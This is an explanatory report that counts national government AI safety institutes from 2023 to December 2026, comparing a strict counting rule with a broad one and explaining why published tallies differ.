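# The number of government AI safety institutes since 2023

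## What counts as a government AI safety institute

A government AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, some by creating a new body and some by giving new duties to an existing one. People who count the institutes disagree on the total, partly because there is no agreed rule for what counts as one. For example, it is unclear whether to include a regulator that also tests models, or an institute that has been promised but has no staff yet.

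### Why governments wanted their own testers

The core work of these bodies is safety evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves where harm is possible. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early tests. Evaluators would measure how much a model helps someone who wants to commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a disinformation campaign. They would also look for harm to society, such as biased outputs or manipulation, attack a system's safeguards to see whether they hold, and check for abilities that could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

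The government's evaluators would use such tests to produce evidence for others to act on. They would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

In 2023 the companies that built the models did nearly all of this testing themselves. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, objected that developers were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The founding paper gives practical reasons for both points: developers' tests followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and national security tests require very sensitive knowledge.

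Sunak also wanted to avoid legislating yet, and he asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not fully understand. A public testing body let the government act without a statute. A week later, he expected that "binding requirements" would probably come in time, as Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. The British institute therefore began without regulatory powers because the government that autumn preferred to learn before regulating. This explains the model well, but it is a weaker reason to treat the absence of powers as essential to it.

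### The founding of the UK and US institutes

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the day of the launch, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote to a House of Lords committee that an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was moving into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government had already invested £100 million in the taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to lead the institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In a progress report in February 2024, the institute's staff wrote that they had been operating for almost eight months, which puts their start in mid-2023, before the institute had that name. By the time of the report, they had also begun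 testing models before release.

The American institute was much less advanced when it was announced. On 1 November 2023 the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) said that the administration "is establishing" it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) uses the future tense. Staff were to write guidelines and benchmarks, evaluate dangerous capabilities, and produce technical guidance for regulators' own rulemaking. The department named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director in February 2024. About a year after the announcement, the department reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute.

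In November 2023, the UK had a working team under a new name, while the US had only a plan for an institute and an agency to host it. Both governments are usually credited with founding an institute that month, which is correct by the loosest standard.

Governments also made their first shared promise about public testing at Bletchley. On 2 November, leaders of the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) met the main AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in public capability for testing and safety research. China had signed the general Bletchley Declaration the day before but, as Rappler reported, did not sign the testing agreement. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent six months later.

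### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the most useful description of the model. It looks at the bodies that existed by autumn 2024 and identifies three that closely resembled each other, which it calls the first wave. These were the British and American institutes and a Japanese one founded in February 2024.

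All three are technical government institutions. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one to NIST, and the Japanese one to the Information-technology Promotion Agency under the economy ministry. Each has a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than for everything its government does about AI. None has regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think this helped by keeping the institutes small, technical and out of political fights. They also note that a government body has some leverage even without a statute, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter rules later.

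One framework divides the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. Research covers the science of testing AI models and making them safer. Standards work includes drafting guidelines and helping turn them into rules that industry follows. Cooperation means linking companies, academics and other governments, including through agreements to share methods and findings. Evaluations are central to the framework because they contribute to all three functions.

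The first wave of institutes fits the scheme less closely than it suggests. As of October 2024, only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had detailed plans and some signs of activity. The Japanese institute had announced that it would not do its own research and development, and seemed likely to rely on tests developed elsewhere. Requiring institutes to publish evaluations they had developed themselves would therefore have left only the UK institute in the first wave. It is safer to count institutes by their mandate than by their output.

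Beyond the first wave, Araujo and colleagues list four more jurisdictions with similar institutions: Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. The EU's AI Office was the clear exception because it has the power to regulate the AI market under the EU's AI Act. It also has a unit for AI safety and treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity. They present their scheme as a simplified snapshot, which is fair because it describes what three governments had built by late 2024, and no government has agreed to be bound by it.

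### What the Seoul signatories promised

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, a short text that the UK government published in full (2024). Signing it did not commit any of them to founding an institute.

The signatories "commend the collective work to create or expand" public or government-backed bodies, "including AI Safety Institutes", that support safety research, testing or guidance. They are praising work already in progress, and institutes are only one example of the bodies that qualify. They also express a "shared intent to take steps" toward a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include", for example, exchanging evaluations or monitoring incidents. Finally, they state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network among key partners.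 The text does not require any signatory to create anything, and it has no deadline, budget or definition of an institute.

The broader Seoul Declaration, to which the statement is an annex, is no stricter. In the version that the UK government published, leaders support one another's efforts to set up or expand safety institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A country could be fully consistent with this passage by funding research or creating a regulator, without setting up a safety institute.

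Publicity for the Seoul agreement probably contributed to the confusion. The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, said the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch the network, but it listed only four signatories that had their own institutes: the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, link to this press release when they write that similar organisations now exist in ten other countries. Ten is the number of signatories other than the UK, counting the EU as a country. Some of those signatories did later found institutes, but the evidence for that has to come from each government's later actions, because signing at Seoul showed only interest.

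### Four choices behind any total

Anyone who publishes a number has settled four matters, whether or not they say so.

The count depends partly on which types of body qualify. Names are a poor guide. Araujo and colleagues point out that governments give different titles to offices with the same job, such as Brazil's environment ministry and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Counting only organisations with "AI safety institute" in their name would also drop an institute when its government renamed it, as both founding governments have since done. Counting by function avoids these problems but requires more judgment. A strict definition includes only national, state-backed bodies with a specific mandate for advanced AI safety, which keeps the entries comparable. A broader definition also includes offices that do this work among many other duties, which is closer to how governments divide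 up their tasks. Even under the broader definition, a body needs some link to the state. Araujo and colleagues left out a Chinese AI Safety Network because they found relatively little government involvement in it.

Counting jurisdictions rather than organisations also helps avoid double-counting. The US has a separate NIST programme that plans to evaluate models, and a British research agency runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, but these programmes don't give either country a second institute.

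It is harder to decide whether regulators should count. They can demand documents and impose penalties, while other bodies depend on goodwill for access to models. One reason to exclude regulators is that they do a different job, so a combined total would be little help in understanding either group. But both may run identical tests, and if the aim is to know how many governments can examine an advanced model, it seems odd to leave out the bodies with the strongest right to do so.

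A legal change proposed in 2026 could affect whether a strict count includes the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the institute still has no legal power to compel companies to share models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October ministers had tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. If Parliament gave such powers to the institute itself, a strict count would exclude it, even though it is the oldest in the world and would have become stronger. The institute would still count if a minister held the powers and it only ran the tests.

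The NIST page for the renamed US institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. The White House framework for testing frontier models is voluntary too, though the administration had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and companies may experience it as one. But informal pressure is nearly impossible to measure across a dozen countries, so a workable rule has to be based on formal powers that the body itself holds and that are in force on the date of the count.

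The stage an institute has reached matters most in its early months, when a government may have only announced it, formally established it, or staffed it and begun operations. Announcements are easy to find, and including them would show how far the idea has spread. But they take little effort to make, and a change of government can quietly end the plans. Counting only operating institutes would be the most informative, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a small office is doing anything. Formal establishment is a sensible middle criterion because it requires more than an announcement and usually leaves a dated public record.

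The EU could be given its own entry, since it signed at Seoul in its own name and Araujo and colleagues expected its AI Office to represent it in the international network. But France, Germany and Italy signed as well, and a list with both the EU and its member states covers the same territory twice, so its total is no longer the number of countries with an institute. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, avoided this problem by naming the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore as countries with institutes and mentioning the EU's office separately. The problem mainly affects counts that include regulators, since a strict count would leave out the EU's office for being one.

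### The strict rule and the broad rule

Two rules apply from here on. Each gives a total only for a stated date.

| Choice | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | National, state-backed, with a mandate for advanced AI safety, under any name | The same, plus regulators whose wider duties include this work |
| Powers | No regulatory powers of its own | With or without regulatory powers |
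| Stage | Established, whether or not fully operating | Announced is enough |
| The EU | Left out | One entry beside its member states |

On the information that Araujo and colleagues had in October 2024, the strict rule gives three clear cases (the UK, the US and Japan), while the broad rule gives at least seven by adding Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. Singapore could have been a fourth case under the strict rule. Its government had designated an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute in May 2024, and Araujo and colleagues left it out of the strict count only because they knew too little about what the centre had become.

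## Counting the institutes country by country

As of 5 December 2026, ten countries have an institute that passes the strict rule. The broad rule adds the EU, Malaysia and Kenya, for a total of thirteen jurisdictions. Several entries are borderline, and deciding them differently could give a strict total from seven to eleven.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Announced | Established | Stage in December 2026 | Strict | Broad |
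|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute (first named AI Safety Institute) | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| US | NIST's renamed AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 | February 2024 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | December 2023 | February 2024 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| EU | AI Office | December 2023 | May 2024 | Operating | No | Yes |
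| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | May 2024 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | November 2024 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | November 2024 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| France | INESIA | 2024, as an evaluation centre | 31 January 2025 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 30 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | Established, work spread over partners | Yes, doubtful | Yes |
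| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 25 November 2025 | 2 June 2026 | Operating | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | DE-AISI | 8 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Operating from two host agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | MY-AISafe | 28 July 2026 | Not yet | In development | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | July 2026 | Not yet | Proposed in a draft policy | No | Yes |

The table dates the American institute to February 2024, when it got a director. Most accounts give November 2023 for the first two institutes, in the UK and the US, but the American one was then only a plan. November 2023 is right for the UK, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its register of AI policies, gives the same month.

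Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, promised an institute in December 2023, and the government opened it two months later. Canada promised one in April 2024 and South Korea in May. Both founded their institutes that November, the month the Network first met.

These older institutes have stayed active. The UK government appointed a new vice-chair of its institute in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). NIST (2026) reported in February that the American centre had hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes recent testing work with its Japanese and Canadian counterparts. No government announced in 2026 that it was closing its institute, so the count has only grown so far.

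### Institutes assembled from existing bodies

The table dates Singapore's institute to May 2024, when the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University received the mandate to become the country's AI safety institute. The centre had existed since 2022, but with a different job. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, lists June 2022 beside Singapore. Treating that as the founding date would wrongly make Singapore's institute the oldest in the world, more than a year older than the British one.

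On the available evidence, Singapore passes the strict rule, which settles the case that Araujo and colleagues left open in October 2024. It is fair to ask whether the institute's mandate is specific enough, since the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that it has a wide scope and must weigh safety against innovation. But the think tank also notes that the institute had already attacked a frontier model's safeguards in a test when most institutes had published nothing of the kind. The institute now tests AI agents and checks whether models remain safe in languages other than English.

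France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. It links existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity. The Centre for Future Generations' comparison lists a French AI evaluation centre, dated July 2024 and hosted by two of those bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE. That centre is counted here as the announcement, so France enters the broad total in 2024 and the strict total in 2025.

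India is the weakest of the ten strict entries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 as a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a small hub within the government's IndiaAI Mission hands projects to universities and other partners. The institute has state money and no regulatory powers, but its stated purpose is research grounded in Indian data, languages and social conditions, which overlaps only partly with testing the most advanced models. Treating the announcement as the founding date is also generous. India stays in the count because the government gave a named body a safety mandate and a budget line. Requiring clear proof that the organisation is at work would reduce the count to nine.

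Germany's institute is the newest and the least settled. The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create it. The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of a body modelled on the British institute (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government began with a "virtual" institution that uses existing capacity at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. The paper adds that the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, after a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed early that month that the virtual institution was operational.

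A count could reasonably leave Germany out. The institute has no permanent legal form, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that four cities are still competing to host it. The Security Council's decision also seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, which is narrower than the mandates of most other institutes.

None of this is enough to exclude it. Requiring a separate legal form would also exclude the British institute, which is part of a government department, and the American one, which is part of NIST. Cyberattacks are a standard subject of safety evaluation, and the ministry has said it will widen the institute's remit in a second phase.

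A more serious problem is that both host agencies are regulators. Industry groups wanted the institute kept clearly separate from them so that AI developers would trust it with their models. The BSI has since said that the institute will not carry out regulation or market surveillance. Under the strict rule, only powers that the institute itself holds matter, so Germany passes. That could change if the government made the institute a permanent part of a regulator, with the same staff doing both jobs. Pralle and colleagues discuss avoiding this by setting up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government.

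The institutes in France, India and Germany each link organisations that already existed. If an institute had to be a single organisation with its own staff, these three would not count, and the strict total would fall from ten to seven.

### Announced, founded or only proposed

Australia's institute counts toward the broad total at the end of 2025 but not the strict one, because it had been announced but was not yet operational. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, and Information Age reported that the industry department would set it up in 2026. It became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

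The announcement gave the institute no power to impose penalties, although Information Age also reported that it would "ensure AI companies comply with Australian laws", which sounds like a regulator's task. Under the same plan, it would advise on where legislation might need updating. In July 2026 the assistant minister responsible, Andrew Charlton, called it "a national testing capability" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). Australia meets the strict rule from June.

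Malaysia is harder to classify. The government presented its institute on 28 July 2026 at the launch of AI Malaysia, a state corporation under the digital ministry. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), a government page, describes the institute as the means of building public trust in AI. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as already established. Four months later, the digital minister told parliament that the government was still "developing" it, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The minister's account is more recent and comes from the person in charge, so Malaysia counts only under the broad rule. Counting the July launch as a founding would bring the strict total to eleven.

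The planned work fits the broad definition reasonably well. Xinhua lists research, testing and assessment of AI safety risks, along with evaluation methods and standards. It is less clear how much will concern the most advanced models. GovInsider describes a body that helps regulators and companies with the risks of adopting AI, so its work could mostly involve ordinary business software.

Kenya has belonged to the Network from the start, but it joined without an institute and still has none. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the San Francisco launch in November 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya does have a draft national AI policy, on which the government invited comments from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications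 and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026).

The government's draft describes the Kenya AI Safety Institute as a future body, although Wählisch names Kenya among the countries with established institutes. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reports that the institute "will also be created" to assess high-risk systems before wide deployment. Techpoint Africa adds that it would test models, attack them to find weaknesses, and track incidents.

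A promise in a consultation draft is among the weakest kinds of announcement, since the final policy could leave it out, but it still counts under the broad rule. If Kenya's final policy let the institute block a deployment, the institute would be a regulator and would fail the strict rule even after opening.

Kenya's example also shows why the Network's membership should not be used as a list of institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026) names ten members, including Kenya and the EU but neither Germany nor India. Australia was a member before it had an institute. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) represented it when Network directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. Australia drew on a national research agency, a university and two private organisations for the Network's joint tests of AI agents.

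### The EU's AI Office and the bodies left out

The EU's AI Office counts only under the broad rule because it is a regulator, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It was announced in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act and included an office to oversee the most advanced models.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU office is not a safety institute at all, mainly because the European Commission designed it to enforce a law and only later gave it an institute's duties. It also points out that the American institute had appointed a head of AI safety 74 days into its setup, while the EU office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 104 days. The first argument is a good reason to list regulators in a separate column. The hiring comparison describes only the situation in 2024, and slow recruitment doesn't change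 what a body is responsible for.

Other candidates fail both rules:

- **Brazil.** The Brazilian government's AI plan includes a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. President Lula announced a structure for algorithmic transparency in August 2026, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). Explaining how algorithms reach decisions is a different task from testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. There is a proposal for a closer match, CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, but CEBRI is a think tank and cannot announce an institute on the state's behalf.
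- **China.** The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025, is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a closer call than Brazil, and a reader who accepts a state-supported coalition as a state-backed body would add one to the broad total.
- **Israel.** The AI Security Research Unit stays out because its mandate and founding date are unconfirmed. A unit that protects the state's own AI systems from attack would not qualify, while one that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities would.
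- **New York.** In November 2026 the state opened a centre at Binghamton University with a remit to test frontier systems independently, as Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reports. The work is right but the government is not a national one, and the US already has its entry.
- **ASEAN.** Leaders of the Southeast Asian bloc adopted a declaration on a regional safety network in October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). A network of governments is not an institute, and only the EU has an entry of its own under the broad rule.

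### Totals by year

The totals follow from the dates in the country table.

| Date | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 (UK) | 4 (UK, US, Japan, EU) |
| End of 2024 | 1 + 5 = 6 (adding the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea) | 4 + 4 = 8 (adding Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France) |
| End of 2025 | 6 + 2 = 8 (adding France, India) | 8 + 2 = 10 (adding India, Australia) |
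| 5 December 2026 | 8 + 2 = 10 (adding Australia, Germany) | 10 + 3 = 13 (adding Germany, Malaysia, Kenya) |

The strict count for 2023 is one, which may look odd to readers used to hearing about two founding institutes. Counting the US institute from its announcement would raise the 2023 figure to two and lower the additions in 2024 to four, without changing later totals.

The broad total is best read as "at least 13" because promises to found an institute are easy to miss. Foundings are usually easy to find in public sources, but a government can make a promise in a budget speech or deep in a draft policy.

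### Whether growth is slowing

Under the strict rule, governments added five institutes in 2024, two in 2025 and two in 2026. Under the broad rule, they added four, two and three. The increase from 2025 to 2026 under the broad rule is a single entry, which could be Kenya's draft policy.

These counts are too small to support many further conclusions. Suppose governments founded institutes at random at a steady rate of three a year, the average under the strict rule for 2024 to 2026. Any given year would then have about an 18% chance of bringing five or more, and a three-year period would have about a 46% chance of including at least one such year. A burst like the one in 2024 is therefore quite likely even if governments' interest has not changed.

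The annual counts also depend on where the calendar year ends. India and France acted on 30 and 31 January 2025. Had both acted five weeks earlier, the additions would have been seven in 2024, none in 2025 and two in 2026, which would look like a collapse followed by a recovery.

Foundings also tend to cluster around international meetings, which makes the series more uneven than chance alone would. The UK launched its institute at the Bletchley summit. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in the month of the Network's first meeting, and India and France acted shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. A major summit can lead governments to found institutes that year instead of the next.

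The Seoul Statement of Intent gives a better reason than the yearly figures to expect slower growth under the strict rule. Nine of the ten countries counted under that rule signed the statement, all except India. Of the ten countries that signed, only Italy has no entry. Nearly all the governments that showed an early interest have acted, so further growth will have to come mostly from other countries. Malaysia and Kenya are the first candidates, but neither has finished founding an institute yet.

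## Why published tallies disagree

Most published counts of government AI safety institutes since October 2024 fall between seven and eleven. Four of them total eleven but are based on three different lists of names. Counts are often based on a list made for another purpose, such as the signatories of a statement or the members of a network. Those lists include governments without an institute and omit some that have one.

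### Seven jurisdictions in October 2024

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with "AISI-like institutions": the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They included bodies with other names because earlier analyses had grouped these bodies with the safety institutes, some governments described their own body as a safety institute, and the bodies filled that role at international meetings.

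All of these reasons can apply to a body that is not operating. Canada had promised C$50 million and signed a partnership with the UK, but had published no update on its institute. Even so, the study's summary describes the five later jurisdictions as having "followed in establishing" institutes or similar bodies.

In practice, the study's rule was close to the broad rule, which counts an institute once it is announced. Applied consistently, the broad rule gives eight institutes for October 2024, because it also counts South Korea, which had promised one in May, a month after Canada. The strict rule gives four: the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore.

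Araujo and colleagues' overview marks several entries as "unclear" or only "potentially" similar to the first wave. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary published later the same month, omits those doubts and counts seven jurisdictions that "have some version of an AI Safety Institute". Iyer also described the first wave as the countries that use the term "AI Safety Institute". Canada used it too, so a rule based on names would have put four countries in the first wave instead of three.

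### The Seoul signatories as a list of institutes

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists a larger number. Its policy chapter credits the US and the UK with the first institutes and says that "additional institutes were pledged" at the May 2024 Seoul summit for Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU. Counting the first two institutes and the nine pledged ones gives a total of eleven.

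These are exactly the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent, as the UK government published it. The match matters because several signatories had not promised an institute. Italy has never announced one, Australia did so only in November 2025, and Germany did so only in June 2026. Japan supposedly pledged its institute three months after opening it.

Kenya's absence also suggests that the list of pledges is based on the Seoul summit rather than the Network, since the same chapter names Kenya among the Network's first members.

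The word "pledged" has some support, because Pralle and colleagues describe the German institute as carrying out a commitment Germany made at Seoul. But the Seoul text does not require any signatory to found an institute. Without Germany, Italy and Australia, the list has eight entries, the same eight that the broad rule gives for the end of 2024.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri apparently took their figure of ten other countries from the Seoul agreement. The figure was nearly right by November 2026, when the count under the strict rule was nine besides the UK, but this was largely luck, because the Seoul list includes Italy and the EU and leaves out India.

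### Why the Network stayed at ten members

The Network has had the same ten members since its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, while the strict count of institutes rose from six to nine between the end of that month and July 2026. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the fact sheet for the launch, names the US as the first chair and lists the UK, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya and the EU as the other members. UKTN's *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) has the same list at the Network's renaming in December 2025, as does UK AISI's July 2026 post, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

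The network's membership didn't grow in step with the number of institutes because a government can join without having one. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. At the end of November 2024, only six of the ten members had an institute that passes the strict rule. France had announced an evaluation centre, the EU took part through a regulator, and Australia and Kenya had no institute. Australia contributed to the launch through its national science agency, CSIRO, which was putting A$2.2 million a year into research on the risks of AI-generated content.

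France, India and Australia entered the strict count between the launch and July 2026. France and Australia were already members, so their new institutes did not change the membership total. India could have become the eleventh member but has not joined. The mission statement has no procedure for admitting new members, and founding an institute does not automatically make a country a member.

Germany signed at Seoul but is represented in the Network only through the EU, whose seat belongs to the AI Office and not to the German institute. Pralle and colleagues note that joint statements with the UK and France suggest the institute will join. If Germany joined as a separate member, the Network would grow by one without a new institute opening.

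The strict total for December 2026 is also ten, but the matching totals don't corroborate each other because the two lists share only eight countries. The Network's list also includes the EU and Kenya, while the strict count includes India and Germany.

Wählisch seems to have based his count partly on Network membership in September 2026. His article lists eleven places with established institutes, the ten Network members and India. The list leaves out Germany, whose new institute the article compares with the others. Removing Kenya and the EU from the list and adding Germany gives the ten countries in the strict count.

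### An old catalogue in a 2026 report

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes a more careful approach than the previous edition and sorts countries by stage:

| Stage in the report | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully operational | UK, US, Japan, Singapore, Israel | 5 |
| Launched | India, France | 2 |
| In development | Canada, South Korea, Germany, Brazil | 4 |
| Network member without an institute | Kenya, Australia | 2 |

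The first three groups add up to eleven, as they did in the edition a year earlier, although the strict count rose from six to eight during 2025. Only eight names appear in both lists. The newer edition drops Italy, Australia and the EU, and adds Israel, India and Brazil. It mentions the EU's AI Office separately, as a body with enforcement powers.

The report credits its map of institutes to All Tech Is Human, a US nonprofit, and links to a 2025 catalogue on the nonprofit's website, in Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Kore and Dhawan call the Paris summit of February 2025 "recent", so they were probably writing in the first half of that year. The map and the catalogue use the same three categories: institutes that are fully operational, institutes announced or in development, and Network members without a formal institute.

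Stanford HAI's report also contains incident data for January 2026, so its information on institutes was at least several months old at publication, and probably closer to a year. This explains the entry for Australia, which had no institute in early 2025. By January 2026 the Australian government had announced one, so Australia belonged in the "in development" group.

Canada and South Korea both founded their institutes in November 2024, before the catalogue appeared, so age does not explain their entries. Kore and Dhawan's middle category includes bodies in "early implementation stages", which might fit an institute only a few months old, but that defence is much weaker for a report published in 2026. According to NIST, South Korea had committed $1.8 million a year for four years to research through its institute's programme. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the Canadian institute wrote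 guidance for the Network on what evaluators should disclose. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) recommits the British and Canadian institutes to working together.

The report lists Germany's institute as "in development" in early 2026, but the government did not decide to create one until June 2026. Pralle and colleagues note that researchers had proposed a design in October 2025, but that was not a government announcement, so the entry was premature.

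Some of the errors are in names and don't change the total. The report names Current AI as France's institute, but Current AI is a separate initiative, launched at the Paris summit to support AI in the public interest. The French institute is INESIA, which writes guidance for the Network. Anyone who looked up Current AI to check the French entry could easily conclude that France had no safety institute. The report also uses the American institute's old name, which the US government dropped in 2025, and lists Singapore's institute as the Digital Trust Centre.

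Israel and Brazil are more doubtful. Kore and Dhawan's article places both in a second wave of institutes that was then emerging, while Stanford HAI lists Israel's as fully operational. The Israeli unit's mandate remains unconfirmed, so this report leaves it out of both counts. For Brazil, Kore and Dhawan point to an institute for environmental applications of AI, announced at the Paris summit. That work is not safety testing, so Brazil still meets neither rule.

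The report's operational and launched groups together contain seven countries. Removing Israel and adding Canada and South Korea gives eight, the strict total for the end of 2025. The report's figure was off by only one despite three errors, because wrongly including Israel partly offset leaving out Canada and South Korea.

### The published totals beside the country record

| Published count | Total | What the list contains | Date of comparison | Strict rule | Broad rule |
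|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues | 7 | Bodies founded or promised, without South Korea | October 2024 | 4 | 8 |
| NIST | 10 | Members of the Network | End of November 2024 | 6 | 8 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 report | 11 | Seoul signatories | End of 2024 | 6 | 8 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 report | 11 | Institutes at any stage, from a 2025 catalogue | End of 2025 | 8 | 10 |
| Wählisch | 11 | Network members and India | September 2026 | 10 | 13 |
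| Cavanaugh and Camilleri | 11, with the UK | Apparently the Seoul signatories | November 2026 | 10 | 13 |

In 2024, the Seoul and Network lists both included too many institutes, even by the broad rule. The published figure then stayed at eleven while the strict total rose from six to ten. Recent counts are closer to the record mainly because more governments have founded institutes and only partly because the lists have improved.

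### How to check a figure

It is usually enough to check a figure's date, its source, the unit it counts and the stage an institute must have reached to be counted. For example, the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that institutes and their equivalents "have been established around the world". It introduces its list of the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia with "including", so it does not present nine as a total, but a reader could easily count the names and quote it as one.

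1. Find the date of the information, which may be much earlier than the date of publication. If an author took the list from someone else, use the date of the original. The ITU's report is from 2025, and the strict total was eight from the end of January that year until December.

2. Find the source of the list by following the footnote or the credit under a map. Where there is none, a few names are good clues. Italy suggests the Seoul signatories, Kenya suggests the Network, and Israel together with Brazil suggests the All Tech Is Human catalogue. The ITU's list includes Kenya, and its next sentence describes the institutes as forming an international network. The nine names are the Network's members without South Korea.

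3. Check the unit. A total may refer to countries, jurisdictions or organisations, and an entry for the EU beside one of its member states means that it is not a count of countries. The ITU names both the EU and France. Without the EU, eight countries remain.

4. Check which stage the author requires, and look for a dated government record of the weakest entries. The ITU's word is "established". Kenya had no institute in 2025, and Australia's did not open until June 2026. Removing them leaves six.

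These checks remove entries that don't belong, but the ITU's list also omits South Korea, which founded its institute in November 2024, and India, which announced one in January 2025. Adding both brings the count back to eight, the strict total for that year.

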